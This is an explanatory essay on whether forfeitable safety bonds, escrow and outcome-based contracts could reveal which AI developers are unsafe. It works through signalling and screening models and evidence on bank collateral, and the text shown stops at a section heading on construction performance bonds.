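# Bonds, escrow and outcome-based contracts as tests of AI developers' safety

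## The problem, and how a forfeitable deposit can sort developers

A safety bond is a deposit, or a guarantee bought from a bank or an insurer, that a company forfeits if its work causes a defined harm. Builders of public works and companies that drill for oil already post bonds. Several recent proposals would extend them to artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Two similar arrangements are escrow, in which a third party holds funds until an agreed condition decides who receives them, and outcome-contingent contracts, in which payments depend on something the parties observe later, such as an accident or a test result. Bonds and escrow both need a trigger, which is the observable event that makes the depositor lose its money.

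A bond sets aside money for victims, and it can also provide information about a developer's safety. A developer usually knows more than anyone else about how likely its systems are to cause harm. This likelihood is the developer's safety type, which regulators, customers and investors want to know. A deposit that is forfeited when harm occurs costs an unsafe developer more, on average, than a safe one, so a developer's willingness to post it can be evidence of its safety type. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the deposit, how long it is held and the chance that someone traces the harm to its source.

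### Two developers that look alike

Suppose two developers each ask a regulator for permission to release a new model. Both have written safety policies, point to good scores on the same public tests, and promise that their model is safe. One developer's model has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and the other's has a 10% chance. Each developer has a fair idea of which risk its own model carries, but the regulator doesn't, and neither does a hospital or bank that is thinking of buying one of the models.

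According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that came up during development and their models' results on internal tests. The leading companies also run more capable systems internally than they offer the public. Some of this secrecy has good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but a careless developer can give the same reasons as a careful one.

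Asking developers to describe their own precautions is of limited help. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which deals with models that companies run in-house, points out that a developer may withhold information about its safeguards when the information would reveal weak ones. It adds that a company under pressure to publish what it finds may prefer not to look very hard.

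Reviewers with special access can examine a developer's claims more closely than outsiders can. The nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed the part on automating AI research in a February 2026 risk report from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected among other things to the sample size and framing of an internal survey about model use. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied an internal review, some monitoring results and the list of survey questions for this work, none of them public, and METR also drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report.

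Such reviews, though, depend on the company inviting the reviewer and on what it lets the reviewer publish. METR published a second assessment in November 2026, on the pace of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted much of it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. Public grading is also limited by what companies disclose. In July 2026 a panel of seven graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, using public data and whatever the companies supplied. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* noted that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. A company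 may not answer because it has something to hide, or because, as Mistral said of the grading, the framework does not suit the way it works.

Buyers who cannot tell good products from bad offer a price for average quality. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof explained how this can lower quality in the used-car market. Owners of good cars decline to sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale falls. This is called a "market for lemons", after the slang for bad cars. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment with AI systems of hidden quality. Participants used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common, though they adjusted in the right direction over time. Partial disclosure helped them avoid the lemons. People would have much less to learn from if harm followed only one release in ten, or one in a hundred.

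Regulators face a further difficulty, because they must prove a breach of the rules while the provider holds most of the evidence. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) starts from this difficulty and treats it as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which informed, self-interested parties choose what the rule-maker wants. A bond is one of the simplest such rules.

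### Signalling and screening

Economists distinguish two kinds of private information problem, and Laffont and Martimort (2001) give the standard definitions in *The Theory of Incentives I*. Adverse selection (hidden knowledge) arises when one party knows something about itself before the contract that the other does not, as when a developer knows its model already contains a flaw. Moral hazard (hidden action) arises when one party does something after signing that the other cannot see. For example, a developer might quietly cut its monitoring budget once it has its licence. Most of what follows concerns adverse selection, because a bond that reveals what type of developer is posting it has to do so before the harm occurs.

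Private information can be revealed through signalling or screening, depending on who moves first. In signalling, the informed party moves first and takes a costly step to show its type. In screening, the uninformed party moves first and offers a choice of terms designed to lead different types to choose differently. In both cases, the outcome is called separating if different types make different choices, which reveals their types, and pooling if they all make the same choice.

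*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic account of signalling. Employers cannot see how productive an applicant is. In the paper's example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and the others 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but an amount y costs the more productive applicants y/2 and the less productive ones y. If employers pay 2 to applicants with at least y* of education and 1 to the rest, reaching the threshold raises anyone's pay by 1. Less productive applicants won't get that much education if y* is more than 1, because it would cost them more than they gain. More productive applicants will get it if y* is less than 2, because it costs them only y*/2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups and confirms the employers' belief that educated applicants are the more productive ones.

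If a unit of education costs unproductive workers a1 and productive workers a2, the thresholds that separate the two groups run from 1/a1 to 1/a2, so the top of the range is a1/a2 times the bottom. The same kind of ratio determines how wide a range of bond sizes can separate safe developers from unsafe ones.

Spence called the difference in costs necessary but not sufficient for education to separate productive from unproductive workers. Suppose education comes only in lumps of 1 or 3 units. One unit costs too little to deter unproductive workers, and three cost too much to be worthwhile for productive ones, so neither amount separates the two groups. Pooling can also happen at a high level of education. If employers assume that anyone below a modest threshold is unproductive, everyone may find it worthwhile to reach it, and the diploma then tells employers nothing about who is productive,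 even though everyone has borne the cost of getting it. Where separation does work, setting the threshold higher than necessary raises the cost to productive workers without improving the sorting.

*Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) gives the standard account of screening. In its model, customers know whether their risk of an accident is high or low, but insurers do not. An insurer can offer full cover at a price that reflects high risk, along with cheaper partial cover that leaves the customer to bear some of any loss. High-risk customers choose full cover, while low-risk customers choose partial cover because they are less likely to have a loss. A developer that posts a bond accepts a share of the loss in much the same way.

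Under this sorting, the low-risk customers go without full cover only because the high-risk customers exist, and the high-risk customers gain nothing as a result. Similarly, safe developers have to tie up money in bonds only because unsafe developers exist.

In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model of competing insurers, no single contract for everybody can last, because a rival can attract low-risk customers by offering slightly less cover on better terms. Under some conditions, no stable set of contracts exists. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko later let firms and customers choose what to disclose, and found that an equilibrium always exists and includes a pooled contract. This disagreement matters more for insurers competing to guarantee developers' bonds than for a regulator, which has no rival on its own territory and can set the terms.

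### A compulsory bond

Let S be the safe developer and U the unsafe one. The model needs these quantities, with i standing for either developer:

- p_i is the probability that developer i causes a qualifying harm.
- q is the probability that outsiders detect the harm and attribute it to the developer.
- B is the size of the bond, and T is the number of years for which it stays locked up.
- k is the carrying cost, the yearly cost of tying up a dollar beyond the interest that it earns. If a deposit earns 4% and the developer could have made 9% with the money, k is 5%.
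- V_i is what permission to operate is worth to developer i, before any cost of the bond.

The law has to define which harms qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make developers liable for catastrophes without proof of fault. The bill defines a catastrophe as the death of 100 or more people, serious injury to 500 or more, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion of property damage, whether in one event or over twelve months. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft bill that uses a different threshold to decide when the government could block a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A lower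 threshold makes qualifying harms more frequent, so p_i depends on where the law sets the threshold as well as on the developer.

The cost of a bond to a developer has two parts. The developer loses each dollar with probability p_i q, because harm must occur and someone must trace it. It also pays k for each dollar and each year. Altogether a dollar of bond costs developer i

p_i q + kT.

This is slightly rough, since it counts the carrying cost for the full T years even when the developer loses the bond early. It does not discount a late forfeit, on the assumption that the developer loses the accumulated interest along with the bond.

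Now let the regulator require the bond of anyone who wants to operate. Developer i goes ahead as long as the bond costs it no more than permission is worth, that is, as long as B(p_i q + kT) is at most V_i. So the unsafe developer leaves if B is above V_U/(p_U q + kT), and the safe developer stays if B is no more than V_S/(p_S q + kT). Keeping out only the unsafe developer requires both, and a bond of the right size exists only if

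V_U/V_S < (p_U q + kT)/(p_S q + kT).

The right-hand side, the cost ratio, is the unsafe developer's expected cost per dollar of bond divided by the safe developer's. If this ratio is 1, the bond costs both types the same, so it cannot sort them.

Suppose a harm always appears within a year and investigators always trace it, so that T = 1 and q = 1. Suppose also that p_S is 1%, p_U is 10% and k is 5%. Each dollar of bond then costs the safe developer 6 cents and the unsafe developer 15 cents, a ratio of 2.5. Let permission be worth $100m to the safe developer and $150m to the unsafe one. The unsafe developer's figure is larger because skipping precautions saves money and time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to firms that put speed first. The ratio of the values is 1.5, well below the cost ratio, so a bond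 above $1,000m and up to $1,667m deters the unsafe developer but not the safe one.

Now suppose that investigators trace only one harm in ten and that the regulator must hold the bond for ten years so that harm has time to appear, with everything else unchanged. The carrying cost is now 50 cents on the dollar for both developers, while the expected forfeit is 0.1 cents for one and 1 cent for the other. The ratio of their total costs drops to about 1.02, so no bond can sort them.

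| | Prompt, traceable harm | Late, hard-to-trace harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection and attribution, q | 1 | 0.1 |
| Years locked up, T | 1 | 10 |
| Safe developer's cost per dollar of bond | $0.06 | $0.501 |
| Unsafe developer's cost per dollar of bond | $0.15 | $0.51 |
| Cost ratio | 2.5 | about 1.02 |
| Unsafe developer leaves if the bond is above | $1,000m | $294m |
| Safe developer stays if the bond is at most | $1,667m | $200m |

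A bond can also drive out the safe developer and keep the unsafe one, which the last two rows do not make obvious. When harm is late and hard to trace, both developers will post a compulsory bond of up to $200m, so the regulator learns nothing, and the bond costs each developer about half the sum deposited. Above $294m, both leave. Between those amounts, only the unsafe developer stays. At $250m, for example, the safe developer would pay about $125m for permission worth $100m to it, while the unsafe developer pays $127.5m for permission worth $150m to it. This can happen with prompt and traceable harm too, if recklessness is profitable enough. If permission were worth $300m to the unsafe developer, bonds between $1,667m and $2,000m would keep only that developer in business.

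Dividing the top and bottom of the cost ratio by q shows what does the damage:

cost ratio = (p_U + kT/q)/(p_S + kT/q).

The cost ratio depends only on the two harm probabilities and kT/q. With no carrying cost, the ratio is p_U/p_S, here 10. As kT/q grows relative to the probabilities, the ratio falls towards 1. Holding the bond ten times as long has the same effect as tracing a tenth as many accidents. Either change lowers the ratio from 2.5 to about 1.18, which is too low for any bond size to work with the example's values. If investigators always trace the harm, the regulator can hold the bond for just under 3.4 years before no size works. If the regulator holds the bond for one year, investigators must trace at least about 30% of harms.

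A longer wait should also raise q, because more harms would be discovered, so the two are not really independent. Choosing the holding period means trading one off against the other, as banks do when they hold back their executives' bonuses.

Even a bond that sorts developers is expensive. At $1,000m, the safe developer gives up $60m of the $100m that permission is worth to it. About $10m of this is the expected forfeit, which someone else receives. The other $50m is carrying cost, the return the money would have earned in other projects. A larger bond within the range costs the safe developer more without sorting any better, as with a higher educational threshold in Spence's example, so the regulator should stay near the bottom of the range. The law must also allow bonds of that size. If it allowed only $500m and $2,000m, both developers would post the smaller bond and neither would post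 the larger.

### A voluntary bond

A compulsory bond requires a law. CNA reported that the United States had no federal AI law in October 2026 and relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. A voluntary bond requires less, because a regulator, an insurer or a large customer can offer a developer a cash benefit, such as a lower fee, for posting one.

If harm is prompt and traceable, a $100m bond costs the safe developer $6m and the unsafe developer $15m. Any benefit from $6m up to $15m separates them. The safe developer posts the bond and receives the benefit, while the unsafe developer finds the benefit too small for the risk and pays the full fee.

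The values V_S and V_U have dropped out. Under a compulsory bond, a developer that refuses loses its permission to operate, so if permission is worth more to the unsafe developer, it will accept a bigger bond. Under a voluntary bond, a developer that refuses can still operate, so it earns V_i whether or not it posts the bond. V_i therefore cancels, and both types weigh the same sum of cash against different costs. The voluntary bond requires only that posting cost the unsafe developer more (a cost ratio above 1) and that both developers still find it worthwhile to operate at the full fee.

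In theory, that gets round the problem of late and untraceable harms, but the regulator would have to know the developers' carrying cost almost exactly. With q at 0.1 and T at 10, a $100m bond costs the safe developer $50.1m and the unsafe developer $51.0m, so a benefit between those two figures still separates them. But that window is only $0.9m wide. If the carrying cost were 5.1% a year instead of 5%, the bond would cost each developer $1m more, and the window would move by more than its own width. A smaller bond does not help, because the window shrinks in proportion. For a $10m bond, it runs from $5.01m to $5.10m.

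The problem gets worse if the two developers have different carrying costs. If the unsafe one can raise money at a tenth of a percentage point less, its cost falls to $50.0m, below the safe developer's $50.1m, and it becomes the more willing of the two to post the bond. The bond then sorts developers by wealth and access to cheap funds, a difficulty lenders know well from collateral. In this setting, the separating range seems to exist only in theory.

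The voluntary version also does less, because it identifies the unsafe developer but leaves it in business. The regulator will want to act on that information, but if developers expect it to, the unsafe one may post the bond too. Suppose that the fee reduction is $8m and that the regulator announces it will inspect developers that decline the bond. Escaping inspection may be worth $1m to a safe developer and $10m to an unsafe one, which has more for inspectors to find. When harm is prompt and traceable, the safe developer weighs a benefit of $9m against a cost of $6m and posts the bond. The unsafe developer weighs $18m against $15m and posts it as well. Once the benefit differs between the types, a version of the earlier condition applies: the unsafe developer's benefit divided by the safe developer's must be below the cost ratio. If the regulator threatens to shut down every developer that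 declines, the benefit becomes V_i again and the bond is in effect compulsory.

A developer could also move first by offering a bond unasked, which turns screening into signalling. Suppose a customer will pay $10m extra to a developer it believes is safe, and believes that any developer whose bond meets a certain threshold is safe. If harm is prompt and traceable, that belief is correct for any threshold between about $67m and $167m. With a threshold below $67m, the unsafe developer would post the bond too, and with one above $167m, even the safe developer would not.

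In Spence's model, employers see how the people they hired turn out and adjust such beliefs accordingly. Customers and regulators get little such feedback, so a mistaken belief about what a bond proves could last a very long time. Even when investigators trace every harm, nine in ten unsafe developers cause none and get their bond back. When investigators trace only one harm in ten, 99 in 100 unsafe developers get it back.

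Suppose now that the developers' types are not fixed, and the unsafe developer could cut its risk from 10% to 1% by giving up the $50m that its shortcuts are worth. This is a moral hazard problem. The carrying cost doesn't affect the choice, because a developer that posts the bond pays it either way. Being careful saves the developer an expected 9% of the bond, multiplied by q. If q is 1, a bond of about $556m is enough to make being careful worthwhile, which is little more than half of what it takes to drive out an unsafe developer that cannot change. If q is 0.1, the bond must be about $5,560m, and if the regulator must also hold it for ten years, both developers would leave the market long before the bond got that large. A bond too small to reveal which developer is unsafe can therefore still improve conduct, but poor attribution prevents it from doing either.

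### What the model takes for granted

The arithmetic assumes that developers know their type, but they may not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, or give robust and quantifiable assurances that it will not do harm. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that their results hold if people's estimates of their own risk are right on average, and that some hold under even weaker assumptions. Bias is a bigger problem, because a developer acts on the risk it believes it poses, so a bond separates confident developers from worried ones. In the prompt and traceable case, with the same values of permission, an unsafe developer that believes its 10% risk is 4% or less will post any bond that the safe developer would post. The least careful developers may well be the most likely to underestimate their risk in this way.

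The model also assumes that developers can pay. Many companies could not afford a bond above $1,000m. A company whose assets are worth less than it might have to forfeit is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause and so is not fully deterred by the prospect of paying. Economists call a cap on what a party can lose limited liability, whether the cap comes from a rule or from a lack of money. Depositing cash with the regulator solves the lack of money only up to the amount the developer can raise in advance, and a catastrophe could cause many times that much damage.

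Companies may also relocate to avoid stricter rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists among the obstacles to governing AI across borders. If a developer can serve the same customers from abroad, local permission is worth little to it, and a bond of any size may drive developers out of the jurisdiction. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers also use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms that build on their models. A developer has little reason to fear losing its bond if another firm is always held responsible.

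A less obvious way for a developer to escape the risk of losing its bond is to insure it against forfeiture. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, insurers must know how much cover a customer holds in total, because a customer who could secretly buy more would no longer bear any of the loss. If the bond's insurer cannot tell safe developers from unsafe ones and charges everyone for the average risk, a dollar of bond costs both types the same, and the cost ratio is 1. The costs differ only if the insurer can judge safety for itself and sets its prices accordingly.

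Finally, the model assumes that someone judges the harm correctly. Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court that enforces the contract, and they treat separately the cases in which both parties know what happened but no court can verify it. With AI, the facts may stay in dispute because harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and responsibility is spread over developers, application builders and users. The quantity q covers harms that go unpunished, but not a safe developer that loses its bond for something it did not do. If each developer faces a further 5% risk of wrongful forfeit in the prompt and traceable case, a dollar of bond costs a safe developer 11 cents and an unsafe one 20 cents. The cost ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.8, and the bonds that sort developers range from $750m to only $909m. False alarms lower the ratio as carrying costs do, by adding the same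 amount to both developers' costs, and a regulator that loosens its standard of proof to catch more unsafe developers will also cause more false alarms.

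## Bank loans secured by collateral

Economists first worked out how a forfeitable deposit can sort people by studying bank loans. Collateral is property that the bank may seize if the borrower does not repay, so it works like a bond triggered by a missed payment. Loans avoid the two worst problems of the basic bond model because the bank knows who owes each payment and when it is due. If collateral sorted borrowers badly even under these conditions, there would be little reason to expect a bond to sort AI developers any better.

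### Why a bank may refuse to raise its rate

Suppose a bank lends $100 for a year to two kinds of firms. A safe firm's project succeeds with probability 0.9 and then pays $140. A risky firm's project succeeds with probability 0.6 and then pays $210. Failed projects pay nothing, so both kinds of project pay $126 on average. The bank can't tell the firms apart, but it knows that two thirds are safe.

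Without collateral, a safe firm will borrow if the repayment is at most $140, and a risky firm if it is at most $210. At a repayment of $140, the bank collects $112 per loan on average. At $141, the safe firms stop borrowing and the average drops to about $85. The bank would then have to charge almost $187 to average $112 again.

Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) prove in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* that a bank may do best to keep its interest rate low and turn some applicants away, which they call credit rationing. Among projects with the same average return, the riskier ones are worth more to a borrower with limited liability, who keeps the gains from success and can lose no more than the collateral. A higher rate therefore drives away the safest borrowers first. It can also lead the others to take more risk, since a firm that was indifferent between two projects will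 now prefer the one more likely to bankrupt it. The bank may even reject applicants who offer to pay a higher rate, because only a risky borrower would gain from paying so much.

A regulator that auctioned permission to release AI models would have a similar problem, because the highest bidder might be the developer that saves the most money by skipping precautions.

### A menu of rates and collateral

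The bank in Stiglitz and Weiss's model offers every borrower the same terms. In Bester's (1985) model, from *Screening vs. rationing in credit markets with imperfect information*, banks can offer a choice between a high interest rate with little or no collateral and a low rate with more collateral.

To see why this sorts borrowers, take a firm that succeeds with probability s. It repays D if it succeeds and loses collateral worth C if it fails, so its expected payment is

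sD + (1 - s)C.

One more dollar of collateral adds 1 - s to this sum, and cutting the repayment by x dollars takes off sx. The firm is indifferent when the two are equal, that is, when

x = (1 - s)/s.

A safe firm, with a probability of success s = 0.9, will pledge another dollar of collateral if the bank cuts its repayment by at least 11 cents. A risky firm, with s = 0.6, needs a cut of at least 67 cents. If the bank offers 30 cents, only the safe firm accepts.

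The risky firm wants a rate cut six times as large in return for posting collateral, although it is only four times as likely to lose the collateral. The rest of the gap arises because firms pay interest only when they succeed, so a lower rate is worth more to the safe firm. A fixed cash discount for posting a safety bond would not widen the gap in this way, because safe and risky developers value it equally.

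Gale (1989), in *Collateral, Rationing, and Government Intervention in Credit Markets*, sets out a version of the model in which seized property is worth less to the bank than to its owner. Suppose the bank gets 60 cents for every dollar of collateral it seizes, and competition holds its average receipts to $108 per loan, just enough to cover its costs. Gale's formulas then give this menu:

| | Unsecured loan | Secured loan |
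|---|---|---|
| Repayment if the project succeeds | $180 | $113.33 |
| Collateral lost if it fails | none | $100 |
| Safe firm's expected payment | $126, all it earns | $112 |
| Risky firm's expected payment | $108 | $108 |

The safe firm chooses the secured loan. The risky firm is indifferent between the two loans, but it would choose the unsecured one if the secured loan required a cent more collateral.

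Banks will not ask for much more than $100 in collateral. Each further dollar costs a safe firm 10 cents on average but brings the bank only 6 cents, so the bank cannot lower the repayment enough to compensate the firm. A rival bank could then win the safe firms by asking for less. Even at $100, the 4 cents lost on each dollar add up to $4 per secured loan. Safe firms bear all of this loss, and risky firms pay the same amount as they would if the bank could tell the two apart.

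*Collateral and bank screening as complements* (Biswas, 2023) describes a case in which a bank asks for more than the minimum collateral. The bank has no competitors and examines the projects of borrowers who pledge nothing. Stricter collateral terms make the secured loan a worse alternative for these borrowers, so the bank can charge them a higher rate. Because the bank then earns more from each good project it finds, it examines projects more carefully.

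The menu can also fail when nearly all firms are safe. If more than about 89% of the firms in the example were safe, a rival could offer every firm the same unsecured loan, and safe firms would prefer it to the secured one. Rothschild and Stiglitz found the same instability in insurance.

A carrying cost weakens the sorting here, as it does with bonds. *Screening good borrowers* (Comeig, Del Brio and Fernández, 2010) restates Bester's model with a cost for every dollar pledged, whether or not the firm fails. If that cost is 5 cents, the safe firm wants a 17-cent cut in interest per dollar of collateral and the risky firm wants 75 cents. The risky firm's figure is then four and a half times the safe firm's, down from six times without the cost.

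### Poor safe borrowers and rich risky ones

The menu works only if safe firms own enough to pledge as collateral. If they own just $50, the bank could offer a loan with $50 of collateral and a repayment of $116.67, which would cover the bank's costs if only safe firms took it. But this loan would cost a risky firm only $90 on average, so risky firms would want it too.

In Gale's model, the bank solves this by refusing some applicants for the secured loan. A risky firm gains $18 on average from an unsecured loan, which it is sure to get, and $36 from the secured one if the bank grants it. Assuming each firm can apply only once, the bank must refuse half of the applicants so that a risky firm can't expect to gain more by applying for the secured loan. As a result, half of the safe firms get no loan, while every risky firm gets one.

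Gale finds that if the government offers subsidized credit to the safe firms that lenders reject, the share of safe firms without a loan rises. Risky firms then have more reason to pose as safe, so lenders must refuse more applicants to keep them out. Subsidizing risky borrowers lowers that share. A public fund that helped small developers post safety bonds could backfire in the same way as subsidies to safe firms if unsafe developers could also draw on it.

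*Credit Markets with Asymmetric Information and the Role of Collateral* (Clemenz) argues, in reply to an early version of Bester's paper, that collateral cannot generally sort borrowers, partly because applicants have limited assets to pledge. Lenders may even benefit from this shortage. *Profiting from the poor in competitive lending markets with adverse selection* (Bernhardt, Koufopoulos and Trigilia, 2021) shows that when collateral is scarce and some projects are not worth funding, lenders can make profits that new competitors do not erode.

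Stiglitz and Weiss raise the more troubling possibility that the people with the most to pledge are riskier borrowers. Some of them may be rich because they gambled and won. Even if everyone has the same tastes, people usually become more willing to risk a given sum as their wealth grows, so wealthier borrowers choose riskier projects. A higher collateral requirement then makes each borrower more careful, but it also drives out the poorer and more cautious ones. Stiglitz and Weiss show that the second effect can outweigh the first and leave the bank worse off.

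The same thing can happen with developers. Suppose a safe start-up has a 1% chance of causing harm and a carrying cost of 15% a year, because its investors expect high returns. An unsafe developer has a 10% chance of causing harm and a carrying cost of 2%, because it has plenty of spare cash. Suppose also that any harm is prompt and traceable. A one-year bond of $100m then costs the start-up $16m, of which $15m is carrying cost, and costs the unsafe developer $12m. If a customer offers $14m extra to any developer that posts the bond, only the unsafe one will accept, and the customer will pay more for the more dangerous product.

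In the notation of the bond model, the unsafe developer finds the bond cheaper whenever its carrying cost is lower than the safe developer's by more than

(p_U - p_S)q/T.

With perfect tracing, this is nine percentage points a year for a one-year bond and 0.9 points for a ten-year bond. If investigators trace only one harm in ten, the ten-year figure falls to 0.09 points, and companies commonly differ by that much.

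The bank in Stiglitz and Weiss's model cannot observe its borrowers' wealth, but a regulator could estimate developers' cost of capital from their accounts. It could then compare each developer only with others in a similar financial position. A guarantor able to judge a start-up's safety might also post the bond for it, as happens in public construction.

### How competition changes the result

How Bester's menu sorts borrowers also depends on how lenders compete. *Competitive equilibrium in the credit market under asymmetric information* (Besanko and Thakor, 1987) models lenders that choose the size of the loan as well as its rate and collateral. Safer borrowers again pledge more collateral, but they pay higher interest rates than risky ones. They also receive more credit than they would if lenders knew everyone's risk. The menu can therefore work without offering safer borrowers a lower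 rate, and a regulator might reward a developer for posting a bond by letting it serve more customers instead of charging it a lower fee.

With only one lender, collateral may have no role. Biswas notes that Besanko and Thakor showed in another article that year that this happens if safe and risky borrowers have equally good alternatives to borrowing. The lender would like to charge safe borrowers more, so it must stop them from posing as risky. Adding collateral to the risky borrowers' loan would not deter safe borrowers, who mind collateral less. This result matters for a dominant insurer or cloud provider that wants to profit from developers. A regulator also faces no competition, but it wants to know which developers are unsafe, regardless of what they could pay.

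Chan and Thakor (1987), in *Collateral and Competitive Equilibria with Moral Hazard and Private Information*, found that who gets a loan can depend on how competition is defined. Under one definition, good borrowers with unlimited collateral can fail to get loans even when the bank has money to lend.

### Bester's menu in the laboratory

Capra, Comeig and Fernandez (2009), in *Moral hazard and credit screening*, tested Bester's menu on 44 students at a European and an American university. Half the students had a safe project with a 90% chance of paying 600 units of money, and the other half had a risky one with a 50% chance of paying 1,080. Everyone started each round with 300 units, enough to cover the largest deposit, so wealth could not affect who posted it.

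In each of five rounds, students chose one of two contracts or took a sure return of 30. Students who chose a contract paid its price if their project succeeded and lost any deposit if it failed. In the first round, one contract had a price of 360 and no deposit, and the other had a price of 166 and a deposit of 300.

Students with safe projects chose the high deposit 85.5% of the time, and those with risky projects chose it 31.8% of the time. An observer who guessed that everyone choosing the high deposit was safe would have been right in 73% of cases, compared with 50% for a blind guess. The choice of deposit was therefore informative, but it separated the two groups much less cleanly than the theory predicts. The design may explain some of the errors, because by the fifth round a risky student who chose the wrong contract gave up only 8.5 units on average, while a safe student gave up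 about 65.

In five more rounds, students could switch to a riskier version of their project after choosing a contract. Switching cut the safe project's chance of success from 90% to 60% but doubled its payoff. Students with safe projects now chose the high deposit only about half the time. Of the 79 high-deposit choices in these rounds, 57 came from students who began with the safe project. The student then switched in 38 of those cases, which left only 19 of the 79 with the 90% chance of success.

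Students with safe projects switched after all 48 of their low-deposit choices and after two thirds of their high-deposit choices. The larger deposit may have made students more careful, but those who planned to gamble also had good reason to choose the smaller one. Switching raised a student's average earnings under every contract, so even the largest deposit was too small to deter anyone who cared only about the average.

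### Why risky borrowers pledge more in practice

In lending data, riskier borrowers often pledge more collateral, the opposite of what Bester's menu predicts. Berger, Frame and Ioannidou's *Tests of Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Theories of Collateral* (2010) reports this pattern in Bolivia, where 9.1% of secured loans ran into repayment problems, compared with 5.5% of unsecured ones.

The usual explanation is that banks already know something about their borrowers. They demand collateral from firms that look risky, to limit their own losses and give the owners a reason to repay. Among firms that look alike to the bank, the safer ones may still be more willing to pledge. The following invented figures show how both can be true at once:

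| Share of firms that fail | Pledged collateral | Pledged nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Good credit record | 2 of 100 (2%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Poor credit record | 20 of 200 (10%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| All firms | 22 of 300 (7.3%) | 44 of 950 (4.6%) |

Firms that pledged collateral fail less often within each group but more often overall, because most of them come from the group with poor records. The raw correlation therefore does not refute the screening account, which is about risk that the lender cannot see. Likewise, an outsider should not take a large bond as a sign of safety without knowing whether the developer offered it or a worried regulator demanded it.

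To test the screening account, researchers need to observe risk that the bank could not, and Bolivia's public credit registry lets them do so. When a firm applied for a loan, the bank could look up defaults from any earlier period and late payments from the previous two months. It could not see late payments that the firm had settled before then, but these remained in the data that Berger and colleagues used. Some firms seem to have exploited this by paying what they owed for two months, moving to a new bank and soon falling behind again.

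Berger and colleagues studied 32,286 loans to 2,676 firms between 1999 and 2003. They measured hidden risk by whether a firm had been at least 30 days late on a payment to another bank three to twelve months before the new loan. Firms that had been late were about two percentage points more likely to have problems with the new loan, from a base of about 4%.

Loans were 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to be secured when the bank could see signs of risk, from a base of about 20%. This fits the view that banks use collateral to discipline borrowers. Hidden risk had no clear effect across all loans, but among firms new to the bank it lowered the chance of collateral by 14 to 17 points, as the screening account predicts. This effect faded as the bank got to know the firm and was gone after about seven months. Both explanations are therefore right, but discipline explains more of the collateral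 in the data, and screening matters mainly for new borrowers.

Comeig and colleagues report a much starker contrast in Spain. They compared 172 loans with real estate collateral and a low interest rate to 151 loans with no collateral and a high rate. About 2% of the secured loans and 32% of the unsecured ones defaulted. They conclude that overconfidence among owners of small firms was not strong enough to prevent the loan terms from separating safer borrowers from riskier ones, since overconfident owners would have pledged their property and then defaulted.

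The Spanish figures are weaker evidence for screening than they appear. A mutual guarantee institution backed every loan, and the sample excludes loans with mid-range interest rates. The data also record which kind of loan each firm took, but not whether it could have had the other kind. An owner who would lose a building by defaulting has a strong reason to repay, so some of the difference in defaults may come from discipline rather than screening.

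Ioannidou, Pavanini and Peng (2022), in *Collateral and asymmetric information in lending markets*, tried to measure screening and discipline separately. They followed 561 Bolivian firms that were borrowing from commercial banks for the first time, over 18 months and 1,650 loans, and fitted a model of which loans firms choose, what banks offer and who defaults. Firms with more hidden risk were less willing to pledge collateral (a correlation of -0.42). They also wanted a larger rate cut for each extra dollar of collateral. This is the assumption behind Bester's menu, and Ioannidou and colleagues know of no earlier study that verified it.

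Posting collateral also lowered a firm's probability of default by 27.6% on average, which is evidence of discipline. The estimates support Stiglitz and Weiss on interest rates too, because riskier firms were less sensitive to the rate, and a 10% rise in rates increased the average probability of default by 16.7%. All these figures depend on the model, because the registry does not record the offers that firms turned down, so Ioannidou and colleagues had to predict them.

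They also simulated a 40% fall in the value of collateral, which made 39% of the loan contracts unprofitable, so banks stopped offering them. A developer that backed its bond with its own shares would create a similar danger, because the shares would probably fall just when an accident triggered the bond. Pledging shares would also do little to reveal how safe the developer is, since its owners would lose that value after an accident anyway. Most theories of collateral as a screening device assume that the borrower pledges something the lender could not otherwise claim, such as the owner's house.

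As lenders learn more about borrowers, they need less collateral. Berger, Espinosa-Vega and colleagues (2006) compared loans before and after lenders adopted a technology that gave them better information about applicants, and found results consistent with a fall in the use of collateral. Better safety testing could similarly reduce the need for bonds. A bank with a few hundred borrowers could also soon see whether those who pledged collateral were safer, since more than 6% of the Bolivian loans ran into trouble. A regulator of AI developers, however, would have few harms to learn from.

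## Performance bonds in public construction

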